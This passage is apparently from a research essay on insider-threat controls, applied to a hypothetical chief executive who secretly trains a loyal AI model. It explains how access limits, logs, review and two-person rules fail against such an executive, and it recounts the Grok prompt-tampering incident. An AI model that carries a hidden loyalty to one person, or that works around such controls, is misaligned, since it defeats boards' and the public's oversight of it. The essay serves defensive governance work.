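- In 84% of the ambitious leader cases, planning began a month or more before the insider left.
- About a third of the insiders used deception to hide their plans.
- Many tried to get access to information that they weren't authorized to see. (Moore and colleagues give 55% in one place and 69% in another.)
- Recruiting other people was part of the definition, and each recruit was one more person who could give the plan away.

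Moore and colleagues conclude that organizations have more chances to detect ambitious leaders than to detect entitled independents, who usually have all the access they need and do little planning. This finding is hopeful but applies only partly to executives. The leaders sought extra access because their employers had divided up the information. A chief executive who can already see and order everything has no need to ask for more access, so this warning sign disappears unless the company restricts him too.

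Another reason for caution is that the 6% partly describes followers who joined for promised rewards, because "leader" here means the person who led the scheme, who was sometimes an outsider. The figure still suggests that an executive's helpers needn't be disgruntled either. Moore and colleagues also warn that nobody can generalize from their cases with confidence, since they chose only cases that reached an American court and had good enough records.

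### Dark personality traits

A personality test might identify ambitious insiders even if they don't complain or miss work. Psychologists often study three traits together as the "dark triad": narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain) and psychopathy (low empathy, impulsiveness and thrill-seeking).

Researchers tested the link with insider attacks in an online experiment with 768 employed adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about an employee whose company had recently denied him a raise. He finds a restricted database left open, learns that several colleagues earn 20% more than he does, and posts the data on the company's website. Participants imagined themselves in his place and answered questions about whether they would do the same. All three traits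 were associated with a stronger intention to post the data. The coefficients were 0.56 for psychopathy, 0.38 for Machiavellianism and 0.29 for narcissism, where zero would mean no relationship.

These are fairly large effects for personality research. But the experiment measured what people said they would do in a story, and the participants averaged 35 years old and weren't chosen for seniority. More importantly, the story includes a grievance. The employee has lost a raise and discovered that he is underpaid, and the researchers measured intention with questions adapted from a revenge scale. So the results show that people with dark traits are readier to retaliate when treated badly, but not what they would do if they were doing well and saw a chance to gain power.

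The order of the traits might even change for power grabs. Posting a salary database gains the employee nothing, and a Machiavellian person is unlikely to do harm that doesn't serve a goal. Secretly controlling a company's AI models would serve many goals, so it seems plausible that Machiavellianism and narcissism matter more in power grabs than in this experiment, but nobody has tested this.

Some researchers have reported a link between narcissism and fraud among real chief executives. They can rarely give a chief executive a personality test, so they tend to use indirect measures, such as the size of his photograph in the annual report or how far his pay exceeds that of the next-highest-paid executive. These measures may also reflect how much power he has over the company. A chief executive who can choose a full-page photograph and set his own pay may also find fraud easier to commit.

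Even a perfectly measured trait would be a poor way to pick out individuals, because so many honest leaders have it. Here is an illustration in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 senior leaders would try to seize power illegitimately if they had the chance, and that 8 of those 10 are highly narcissistic. Suppose that 20% of the other 990 are highly narcissistic too, which is 198 people. Then the chance that a narcissistic leader is one of the dangerous ones is

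8 / (8 + 198) ≈ 4%.

Knowing that someone is highly narcissistic raises the estimated risk from 1% to 4%, but 96% of people with the trait are still innocent. If organizations favour self-confident people when they promote, so that 40% of honest leaders are highly narcissistic, the estimate for highly narcissistic leaders falls to 2%. Narcissism would then be a weaker warning sign among leaders than among other employees.

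A board can still consider personality when choosing an executive. It could reasonably count extreme entitlement against a candidate, because it doesn't have to prove that he would do anything wrong. But investigating sitting executives because they are narcissistic would be unfair and mostly futile.

### The case that grievance still matters at the top

Ambition may accompany grievance rather than replace it, because powerful people often feel wronged. Arnold had war injuries, lawsuits, debts and a series of professional setbacks, and he believed that Congress had victimized him. Some psychologists who assess insiders say that, when they looked beyond the obvious, they rarely found one driven by greed or ideology who hadn't also become disgruntled at work. If they are right, the 6% in the ambitious leader cases may mostly reflect how little the court records contained about people's feelings.

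Coups are the closest historical parallel to these power grabs, and grievance helps explain them too. In a 1973 study of the grievances of military coup-makers, the political scientist William Thompson gave a large role to complaints about the armed forces' own interests, such as their budgets and their independence from civilian control. On this view, the people who overthrow governments are often angry employees of the state, which would make them more like Davis Lu than the contrast between ambition and grievance suggests.

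There are good reasons to be cautious here. Officers who have just overthrown a government need a justification, and a list of wrongs is a better one than a wish to rule. Many armies have similar complaints and never attempt a coup, so the lack of a comparison group is as much of a problem here as in the sabotage study. Institutional grievances also look different from personal ones. A general who thinks the government is underfunding the army might work hard, get on well with his colleagues and sound patriotic. The equivalent in an AI company might be an executive who believes that regulators or his own board are about to let a reckless competitor win. His colleagues would probably see this as conviction rather than grievance, and many of them would agree with him.

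In the most plausible version of the argument, which is narrower, leaders respond to triggering events as other insiders do, but the typical event is a threat to their status or a lost contest for control. Cases involving less senior employees offer some support for this. In one of Keeney and colleagues' cases, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the company's critical software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, a logic bomb (code he had planted to run later) deleted the software. The damage exceeded $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs. He reacted to a loss of control by making sure that he alone controlled something essential, and a chief executive who fears his board could do the same with an AI system.

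The evidence about leaders themselves is a handful of stories. Arnold fits, and so does the chief information officer's later hacking, although he had left the company by then. The head of public finance doesn't seem to fit, because the competitor's offer looks like an opportunity and nothing in the account suggests that he had lost a contest. Moore and colleagues allow for this in their model of the ambitious leader, where a competitor's proposal is one example of a precipitating event. His case also fits Davidson and colleagues' expectation that many leaders would act only on an opportunity they hadn't sought.

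A security team that watches only for setbacks would therefore miss some of the most dangerous moments. A board fight over the hypothetical chief executive's powers should raise concern, and a threat to remove him should raise more. The team should also be concerned when his company's AI becomes good enough to build the next model with little human help, even if he is happier than ever.

### A verdict on each sign

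None of the conclusions below rests on a representative sample of executives. The fraud data include executives but don't separate their red flags from other people's. The theft cases include at least one senior manager, and the remaining evidence applies to executives only by analogy.

| Warning sign | Does it work for an ambitious executive? | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lateness, absence, poor performance | Probably not | Reasoning from his position: nobody logs his hours, and his results may be excellent |
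| Disciplinary record | No, unless someone above him has used their authority | Arnold's record; analogy from fraud cases |
| Complaints and visible resentment | Only if he also feels wronged | Dissatisfaction in about one of 17 ambitious leader cases |
| Living beyond one's means | No, if he wants power rather than money | Reasoning from motive |
| Narcissism or entitlement | Raises the odds a little, but too common to single anyone out | An online experiment about revenge; an invented base-rate example |
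| Refusing to share duties, bullying | Possibly | Goes with longer frauds, but with no breakdown by rank |
| Seeking extra access | Only where the organization limits his access | Theft cases |
| Recruiting helpers, long planning, deception | Yes, and probably the best of these signs | Theft cases; he still has to prepare |
| A threat to status or a lost contest for control | Partly, and a sudden opportunity matters too | Individual cases |

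The warning signs that still apply best are actions a person takes to carry out a plan, such as the chief executive's order to keep information from the board. A director could learn of that order without knowing anything about the chief executive's mood, personality or motives. The signs that no longer apply are mostly those of an unhappy or unreliable employee.

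## When the harmful act is authorized: which controls still work

Organizations rely heavily on technical controls to catch insiders who are preparing to do harm. These controls limit what people can do on a system and flag odd behavior. Security teams build most of them to catch people who break rules. The hypothetical chief executive breaks no rule when he orders a secretly loyal model, so a control's value depends on which standard it enforces and who sets it.

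### How a control decides that something is wrong

Access limits check only whether a person has permission. When an engineer tries to open a set of training data, the system lets him in only if his name is on a list. People write that list, normally following the organization chart. A manager requests access, a system owner approves it and an administrator changes the settings. An executive who commands all three can get any permission he wants, and a report on who has exceeded their access will then correctly show no violation by him.

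Anomaly detection compares a person's activity with their usual pattern. In 2005, Keeney and colleagues called these tools expensive and "only minimally effective". Newer ones are presumably much better, but better software doesn't solve the problem with executives. An analyst who receives an alert has to find out whether the odd behaviour has an innocent explanation, and the natural way is to ask whether somebody approved the work. If the chief executive set up the project, the truthful answer is yes. The project also becomes part of the usual pattern for everyone working on it.

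In the 2005 sabotage cases, people often discovered the sabotage because of the damage it caused. An irregularity in the data or system revealed 63% of the incidents, and a system failure revealed 42% (some involved both). People outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71% of the incidents. A secretly loyal model would probably cause no irregularity or failure that they could notice.

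### Management override

Accountants have worked for decades on a similar problem called management override, in which a senior person sets aside a control that binds everyone below them. For example, a finance director might tell a bookkeeper to record an expense as an investment, while the company's checks on every other transaction still work. Under ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, auditors must assume this risk exists in every company, even if the controls look good or the managers seem honest.

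*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 alleged accounting frauds at American public companies between 1998 and 2007. The Securities and Exchange Commission named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of them. The share among all accounting frauds is probably lower, because the regulator probably prefers large cases with senior defendants. Still, public companies must have auditors and generally have approval procedures too.

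Auditors respond by testing the records directly. They examine individual accounting entries, look for bias in managers' estimates and ask for the business reason behind unusual transactions. In each test, they check how managers used their powers, not whether they had them. At listed American companies, a committee of independent directors also hires and pays the auditor, so a finance director can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

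This approach should transfer fairly well to executives who control AI systems, because their ability to override controls comes from their rank. The main gap is the lack of an outside standard. Accounting rules define what counts as an investment regardless of the finance director's opinion, but no comparable rules specify whose wishes a company's AI model may put first. An auditor would need the company to specify this in advance and to tell the board before changing it.

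### A test at the US Treasury

In early 2025, the US Treasury gave two newcomers unusually wide access to the systems that pay the government's bills, and a contractor's document called that access an insider threat. The case is a good test of whether insider-threat categories work when access is authorized. It isn't evidence of a power grab, and neither the judge nor the auditors who examined the case described it as one.

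The newcomers belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created on January 20 to modernize government technology. Thomas Krause led the Treasury's DOGE team while remaining chief executive of a software company. The only other member was Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for several of Elon Musk's companies. The systems belonged to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The federal judge Jeannette Vargas noted in *Opinion and Order* (2025) that the bureau handles about 88% of federal payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent approved a plan for the team to study the systems for four to six weeks and look for ways to reduce fraud. The team also helped identify foreign aid payments that might conflict with a presidential order.

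Bureau staff recognized the risks from the start. *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025), sworn by the career official who oversaw the bureau's information security, describes their precautions. Elez could connect to the payment systems only through a bureau laptop that logged his activity. He could edit copies of the source code in a sealed-off environment, but he was supposed to have read-only access to the payment data. Krause had no account and could only look over the shoulder of someone who did.

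On February 3, a threat intelligence centre that the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton runs for the bureau sent Treasury officials a warning. Its author called even read-only access an "unprecedented insider threat risk" and urged Treasury to suspend it immediately, according to The Washington Post's *Treasury Department was warned DOGE access to payments marked an ‘insider threat’*. A senior career official had separately sent Bessent a memo about the risks, which included exposing American spies abroad. One of the newspaper's sources said Bessent approved the memo's recommendations for reducing those risks.

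Booz Allen gave a different account of the warning. It said it had not conducted a threat assessment or made recommendations about DOGE, and that a subcontractor had put "unsubstantiated personal opinions" in a draft, according to Virginia Business' *Booz Allen fires subcontractor who wrote document about DOGE access to Treasury* (2025). The company dismissed the subcontractor.

Gioeli's statement, dated after the warning, supports the Treasury on several points. He swore that its leaders were "fully aware of the risks" and had tried to reduce them. He knew of no policy that barred political appointees from the systems. A preliminary review of the logs had found no unauthorized use and no use outside the scope "directed by Treasury leadership".

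So the bureau measured proper use partly by what the leaders had asked for. A review like this can show whether Elez followed his instructions, but not whether the instructions were proper. Gioeli and the subcontractor agreed that the access carried an insider risk, since Gioeli's own list includes "insider threat risk", but they disagreed about whether the safeguards were enough. Calling the access an insider threat couldn't settle that disagreement, because Bessent had the authority to accept the risk and the subcontractor could only advise him not to.

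Nineteen states sued, and a court restricted the team's access from February 8. Judge Vargas extended most of the restrictions on February 21. She thought the career staff had done their best, but she called the launch "chaotic and haphazard" and found that the states would probably succeed in showing the process was arbitrary. She was less sympathetic to their other claims. The states had no evidence that the two men weren't Treasury employees, and privacy law lets employees see records they need for their work. The government had also rebutted allegations that the team might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system.

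The government then supplied more detail about vetting and training. Its *Memorandum of law in support of motion to dissolve the preliminary injunction* (2025) quotes the court's finding that these submissions "largely" met its concerns. In April the court agreed to let a new team member use the systems, once he had completed hands-on training and a financial disclosure.

### What the auditors found

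The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked how the bureau had applied 14 standard security controls to Elez. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) rates five of them as fully implemented.

| Area | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granting and removing access | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Protecting systems from unauthorized software and changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
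| Keeping information confidential | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the five controls on access was complete, compared with five of the other eight that applied. The bureau let Elez into the systems before he had finished his security training or signed its security rules. Officials had assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop must have signed. The laptop's own protections held up better, and they blocked a USB device that he connected. (Connecting one didn't in itself break the rules.)

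This roughly fits the idea that authority weakens the decision to grant access more than it weakens software already running. But GAO blamed missing procedures, not pressure from superiors, and it didn't check how the bureau treats ordinary recruits, so the same gaps may exist for everyone.

Two of the failures are especially relevant. First, the bureau mistakenly gave Elez's account permission to create, change and delete data in one payment system. GAO says the bureau made this mistake on January 31 and corrected it on February 1, before Elez first used the system. But Gioeli swore that staff found the error on February 6, the day after Elez used the system in a supervised session. GAO found no evidence that anyone had changed the data, and officials didn't believe Elez knew he could change it.

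The mistake came from a confusing request form. Its entries had switched between read-only and "read/write" access several times, and the last one before approval was "read/write". A check that compared his account's access only with that last entry would have found nothing wrong.

The second failure was an email that Elez sent without approval on January 30, giving two DOGE staff at another agency a file with details of payments to more than 350 people. The file had a password, but the email included it, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted. The bureau's software didn't stop the message because officials had set it up mainly to catch personal data leaving the federal government, in effect treating transfers between agencies as normal. They found the email only when they examined the laptop after Elez had resigned.

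The bureau considered the disclosure low risk because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates. Treasury's inspector general also concluded in June 2026 that a DOGE staff member had sent the data improperly, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats press Bessent for answers on DOGE access to Treasury systems*.

According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Under Fire After GAO Audit*, Bessent told Congress that he took responsibility, but insisted the access had effectively been read-only and said the department had "tightened protocols". The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and took no clear position on the others. Part of its defence was that some of its procedures didn't apply to Elez because he worked for the Treasury and not the bureau.

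### The same act with and without the chief executive's order

An incident at Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how much controls depend on who gives the order. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. It didn't name the person. In February, the company had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor its answers around the clock.

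If the chief executive had ordered the May change (xAI's statement gives no reason to think he did), Grok's instructions and replies would have been the same, but xAI might have had no policy violation to announce. The reviewers would have been checking an order from the person who runs the company, and would probably have approved it.

Users would still have noticed the strange replies, because they could judge them without knowing who had approved them. Published instructions would help for the same reason, as long as the company actually gives the model the instructions it publishes. Neither safeguard would do much against a hidden loyalty that the chief executive's team had trained into the model, because it would not appear in the instructions and might rarely affect the answers.

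Engineers at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX said that its founder and chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, ordered them to give Alameda Research privileges that ordinary customers lacked. Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda, which traded on the exchange. Court records show that the engineers let Alameda run up enormous debts to FTX and exempted it from the automatic sales meant to limit losses.

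Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and worked on its code, testified that Bankman-Fried told him to create these privileges. Bankman-Fried testified that he wanted to protect Alameda from mistaken liquidations and didn't know the details. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The engineers were allowed to change the software, so access limits didn't protect FTX. Its customers learned of the problem in November 2022, when many tried to withdraw their money and the exchange couldn't pay. The hypothetical chief executive would leave no such shortfall. FTX also had no one who could overrule its founder. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, told the court that many of its entities had never held a board meeting.

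### Logs

System logs helped identify the insider in 70% of the 2005 sabotage cases. Because many insiders had tried to hide their identities or actions, Keeney and colleagues recommended protecting the logs from tampering. But an executive may command the people who keep the log, and he usually acts through other people, so the log contains those people's names rather than his.

Krause's access at the Treasury illustrates the second problem. He could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him data. No log linked him to the data he viewed this way, and the bureau couldn't give GAO a complete list of what he had seen. A log therefore constrains an executive only if it records both who requested an action and who carried it out, the executive can't alter it, and someone outside the executive's control reads it.

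Guaranteeing an outsider access to the log can be hard. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), an audit released in September, covers six other agencies, none of which supplied everything the auditors requested. Two reported no security incidents involving their DOGE teams, but GAO couldn't verify this because they denied it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Another agency's general counsel questioned GAO's legal authority to conduct the audit, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. GAO insisted that it had the authority but finished the audit without the records. An auditor of an AI company would need some way to enforce a right to the logs, such as a regulator's power to compel disclosure.

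A hired contractor has less protection than GAO because the client can end the contract. Security Management's *Treasury Department Cancels Booz Allen Contracts, Citing Past Insider Threat Incident* reports that Treasury cancelled all its Booz Allen contracts in January 2026, although the reason Treasury gave was a contractor's earlier theft and leak of tax records.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Keeney and colleagues recommended it for system administrators because a saboteur would then need a colleague's help to release harmful code. It constrains people up to a certain rank, which is that of the lowest person who commands everyone involved. If one team at the AI company trains the model, a second tests it and a third releases it, no engineer can easily slip in a loyalty alone. The chief executive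 commands all three teams, so the division doesn't bind him. (Why subordinates go along with such orders is a question for the next section.)

Controls can constrain an executive only if someone who doesn't report to the executive controls at least one essential step. That person could be a safety reviewer appointed by the board, or an outside evaluator whose approval the company needs before release.

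Federal payments involve a separation of duties between departments. Agencies certify their own payments, and a Treasury bureau processes them. When the DOGE team's new process flagged possible foreign aid payments, the State Department reviewed them, so the Treasury team wasn't deciding alone. This separation limits officials in both departments, but it limits a president much less because he is in charge of both. For a president, the relevant separation is from Congress and the courts.

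### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve or carry out a sensitive action. Keeney and colleagues recommended it for critical changes to systems and data. They had in mind saboteurs who had no say in choosing the second person, but an executive often does. The rule constrains an executive only if he can't dismiss or replace the second person, and if that person understands what they are approving.

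Replacement matters a good deal. Suppose that each possible approver has an 80% chance of refusing an improper order. An approver who can't be replaced will stop four such orders out of five. If the executive can go through three approvers in turn, the chance that at least one of them agrees is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

With ten approvers it is 89%. The 80% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. In practice a resignation attracts attention, which might stop the executive before he reaches the third approver. But a rule that seems strong can be much weaker if he controls appointments.

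The Treasury case shows how quickly a senior post can change hands. According to The Washington Post, David Lebryk, a career official, objected to Krause's demands to stop foreign aid payments because he thought stopping them would be illegal, and then resigned. Krause (2025) told the court that by February 5 Bessent had delegated the duties of Fiscal Assistant Secretary to him. Those duties include overseeing the bureau, which had been restricting Krause's access. Bessent was entitled to make the appointment. Vargas also found that the team's work had not interrupted any payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency.

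Boards have particular trouble with the second half of the condition, understanding what they approve. A director who reads a two-page summary of a training run can approve it in good faith without knowing that the model has a hidden loyalty. He would need technical advisers who don't work for the chief executive.

### Access removal

Access removal is the simplest of these controls, and the employers in the 2005 study often neglected it. In 26% of the cases, a former employee or contractor could attack because nobody had disabled his access. Keeney and colleagues had information on shared passwords in 26 cases, and in 65% of those cases the organization hadn't changed the passwords when the person left.

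When an executive has approved access, the difficulty is finding someone who can order it cut off. The bureau removed Elez's access on the day he resigned and needed only Secretary Bessent's confirmation that Elez had left. Suspending access while the team was still working was harder because Bessent had approved it. The subcontractor recommended suspension without success, but the courts could impose it because Bessent couldn't overrule them.

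A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but directors don't usually administer computer accounts, and the people who do will have been taking his orders. The board can still cut off his access if it has already named someone who will act on its instruction alone and who has the technical means to do it.

Even then, removal might come too late, as it did with Davis Lu's kill switch. A loyalty already trained into a model would remain after the chief executive lost access. The board would have to treat the model as suspect and not use it to develop successor models until independent experts had examined it.

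## When the organization helps: from lone insiders to willing or obedient staff

Davis Lu could write his kill switch alone, but the hypothetical chief executive probably can't train a model without a team that does what he asks. Research on insiders who act alone and against their employer doesn't cover this help from the employer's own staff.

### How often insiders have help

Most insiders in American court cases seem to have acted alone. In the Software Engineering Institute's collection of about 1,100 insiders, 128 (11.5%) colluded with another insider. Another 171 had help only from outsiders, and 683 had no help at all. The institute had no information on whether the other 123 had help. Of the remaining 982, 13% colluded with another insider. Even if all 123 had colluded with another insider, the share would be only 23%.

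Collusion looks much more common in ACFE's fraud survey, where 49% of cases had more than one perpetrator:

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 |

Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. ACFE includes vendors and customers who joined in, and other employees made up only 48% of the accomplices. Its cases also come from all over the world, and in the United States and Canada only 33% had more than one perpetrator. If the worldwide mix of accomplices applies there too, the share of North American frauds with a second insider is roughly

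0.33 × 0.48 ≈ 0.16,

which is fairly close to 13%.

The median loss with three or more perpetrators is almost six times the median with one. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily. This is plausible, because separation of duties only works if the people it separates don't cooperate. But a bigger scheme may also need more people, and a senior person can recruit more accomplices. The loss figures don't show which of these explanations matters most.

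Neither source reveals much about the chief executive's team, because both count only people who took part in wrongdoing. An engineer who prepares training data for a project the chief executive approved may not know anything is wrong. If investigators uncovered the plan, they might record one insider and no collusion, even if 20 people had worked on it.

### Corrupt individuals and corrupt organizations

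In *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?*, Pinto, Leana and Pil (2008) draw a more useful distinction, based on who mainly benefits from the corruption and whether the people involved have to work together.

In an organization of corrupt individuals, many members break the rules for their own benefit, usually at the organization's expense. One example is a police department where most officers take bribes. Nobody has to coordinate this, because it spreads when people copy each other or assume that everyone else is already doing it.

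In a corrupt organization, a group works together to do wrong for the organization's benefit. Senior managers usually start the wrongdoing, acting directly or through subordinates. The victims are normally outside the organization, such as customers overcharged through price-fixing. One small group is enough to make an organization corrupt in this sense.

The chief executive's plan mixes the two:

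| | Corrupt individuals | Corrupt organization | The chief executive's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who mainly benefits | The individuals | The organization | The chief executive |
| Who suffers | The organization | People outside it | The board, shareholders and perhaps the public |
| Where it starts | Among staff, often at the edges | At the top | At the top |
| Must people work together? | No | Yes | Yes, unless AI can do the team's work |

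Pinto and colleagues focus on money but accept that power over others can also be a benefit, so the chief executive counts as a corrupt individual. He is unusual because he can use the methods of a corrupt organization, and his staff may sincerely believe they are acting for the company's benefit.

Controls built for corrupt individuals can fail here, partly because the people who run them answer to the chief executive. Pinto and colleagues also point out that a company that works hard to stop corruption against itself may do little to discourage corruption on its behalf. Punishing the individuals who get caught may not help either, because senior managers often deny knowledge and blame the subordinates who carried out the plan.

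Hiring checks might even make things worse. Tests of honesty and conscientiousness can predict which employees will steal, so they are a sensible defence against corrupt individuals. But Pinto and colleagues suggest that conscientious "good soldiers" may be more willing to do wrong when they think it helps the organization, though they admit that little is known about this. If they are right, a company that screens out likely thieves could end up with staff who readily follow bad orders.

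In *Two Concepts of Corruption* (2013), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes something similar in government. He argues that institutional corruption gets too little attention because it is so close to an official's normal duties. The people responsible are often respectable officials trying to do their jobs. Most of the chief executive's engineers would probably also be respectable people trying to do their jobs.

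### Why staff take part

Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton studied what they called crimes of obedience, which are acts that people commit on orders although the wider community considers them illegal or immoral. Their main example was the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Two parts of their explanation also fit an office. The first is authorization: an order from a legitimate superior seems to make the decision his responsibility, so subordinates stop asking whether the act is right. The second is routinization, in which people divide the work into ordinary tasks and concentrate on doing each one well. (The third part, dehumanization of the victims, matters less when the work is training a model and no victim is in sight.)

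The best-known evidence on obedience comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale. In the early 1960s he asked volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time the man got an answer wrong. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. When volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) went all the way to 450 volts.

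Two variations of Milgram's experiment are closer to the situation of the chief executive's team. In one, the volunteer did a supporting task while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers (93%) continued to the end. In the other, two of Milgram's assistants posed as volunteers and refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers (10%) continued to the end. The first result is worrying because most engineers on a large project do supporting tasks. The second suggests that even two open refusals can change what others do.

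Milgram's experiments face serious objections. The writer Gina Perry went through his archives and found that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often went beyond his script. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project, not out of obedience. They point out that volunteers were least likely to comply with the bluntest instruction, which told them they had no other choice. If they are right, a chief executive with an inspiring mission would be more dangerous than one who just gives orders.

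People can also slide into wrongdoing without a dramatic order. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), Ashforth and Anand explain how a corrupt act that needs several people's cooperation becomes a normal part of work. The first decision becomes part of the organization's procedures, people justify it, and newcomers learn it as normal practice. At the AI company, the first step might be a setting that lets the chief executive overrule the model's refusals in an emergency. The team that trains the next model would find the setting in the documentation and keep it. A later team might widen it, and by then nobody would remember deciding that the model should obey the chief executive.

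Some employees do wrong to help their organization. Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham call this unethical pro-organizational behaviour. A typical example is hiding a product's faults from customers to protect the company. In a related study with Marie Mitchell, they found that people who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to act this way if they also believed strongly in returning favours. This finding applies to the engineers only while they think the loyal model is good for the company, so the chief executive would need a cover story, such as protecting the company from a hostile takeover or foreign spies.

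The remedy depends on why staff help. An engineer who is only obeying might stop if the board told him to. One who believes in the project would first need to see that it harms the company or the public. Staff who help out of routine are harder to stop, because they don't think there is a decision to make.

Silence among staff makes this worse. Pinto and colleagues describe the "Abilene paradox", in which every member of a group privately disagrees with a plan but publicly goes along with it. Each engineer on the team might dislike the project but take the others' silence as approval.

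### What coups show about rank

Coups are a good place to study this problem because a coup's success usually depends on whether thousands of people go along with it. In his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and sorted them by their leaders' rank. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and junior officers or enlisted men lead coups from the bottom. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports Singh's finding that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher ranks.

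Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found the same pattern in a separate dataset covering 1950 to 2017. They also give Singh's totals, which are 471 attempts and 238 successes, or a success rate of 51%. Officers from the middle and bottom led 197 of the attempts. For a rough idea of how large the gap could be, suppose that a third of those 197 succeeded and that all the other attempts came from the top. The success rate at the top would then be

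(238 − 66) / (471 − 197) = 172 / 274 ≈ 63%.

Albrecht and colleagues counted 477 attempts, of which 229 succeeded and 286 came from below. If we again guess that a third of the attempts from below succeeded, the success rate for the others is about 70%. The guess is only an illustration, but a gap of around 30 percentage points would fit both sets of totals.

The two datasets define the top differently. Albrecht and colleagues classify a coup by whether its leader already belonged to the political elite, whatever his rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, which they count as a coup from below. He was still a colonel when he moved against General Naguib in 1954, but they count that as a coup from the top because by then he belonged to the ruling junta. This definition probably suits companies better, since a founder with no grand title can have more influence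 than a vice-president.

Singh's explanation is that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his book's definition of such a game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers mostly want to avoid a civil war and being on the losing side. Many of those he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported.

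A small example shows why beliefs about the outcome can outweigh preferences. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer 10 points, and that supporting the government is worth 1 point to him because he prefers it. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he expects

- 1 − 10*p* from supporting the government
- −10(1 − *p*) from supporting the coup.

An officer who dislikes the plotters will still join them if he thinks their chance of winning, *p*, is above 0.55, because the coup is then the better choice for him.

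Senior officers are well placed to create that belief. They have the connections to control what other officers hear, and their claims to have the army's support are credible. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call a meeting of the top commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander sees the others apparently agree. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could win this way against a majority that would have preferred the old government, because those in the majority don't learn how many others share their preference.

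### Doubts about Singh's explanation

Higher-ranking plotters seem to succeed more often, but it's less clear that this is because they make success look certain. Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, points out that they may just command more soldiers and weapons. Senior officers can also wait for a good moment, which would raise their success rate even if they had no special talent for persuasion.

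Singh's choice of cases is another problem. Orbach complains that starting in 1950 leaves out important coups in Europe, China and Japan, and that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana. He also thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. In Japan in 1936, for example, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior officers seemed ready to join them. After the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down, nobody important could support it.

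Rank doesn't guarantee success either. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* discusses the Soviet coup of 1991, which failed although the top officers all supported it. Singh argues that they handled information badly. Boris Yeltsin's side convinced people that the plotters were old, weak and losing their troops, and the plotters became so unsure of their soldiers that they called off the attack on parliament. The case fits his theory fairly well, and it also shows that a senior person can quickly lose the advantage of rank.

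### From generals to chief executives

An executive can make a decision look settled, much as a general can. He can tell the team that the board knows, the lawyers have approved and the other departments have agreed. Few engineers could check all of this, and each would see the rest of the team carrying on. Singh's mechanism should therefore transfer quite well to open moves, such as a chief executive ignoring a board vote and telling staff to keep taking his orders.

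It transfers less well to secret ones. A coup leader wants the whole army to know that he is winning, whereas an executive hiding a loyalty in a model wants almost nobody to know. He can use the appearance of agreement within his team, but announcing his support more widely would expose the plan. Refusing should also be easier in a company than in an army. An officer who picks the wrong side may go to prison or die, while an engineer who refuses an order will usually just lose his job, and a good AI engineer can find another.

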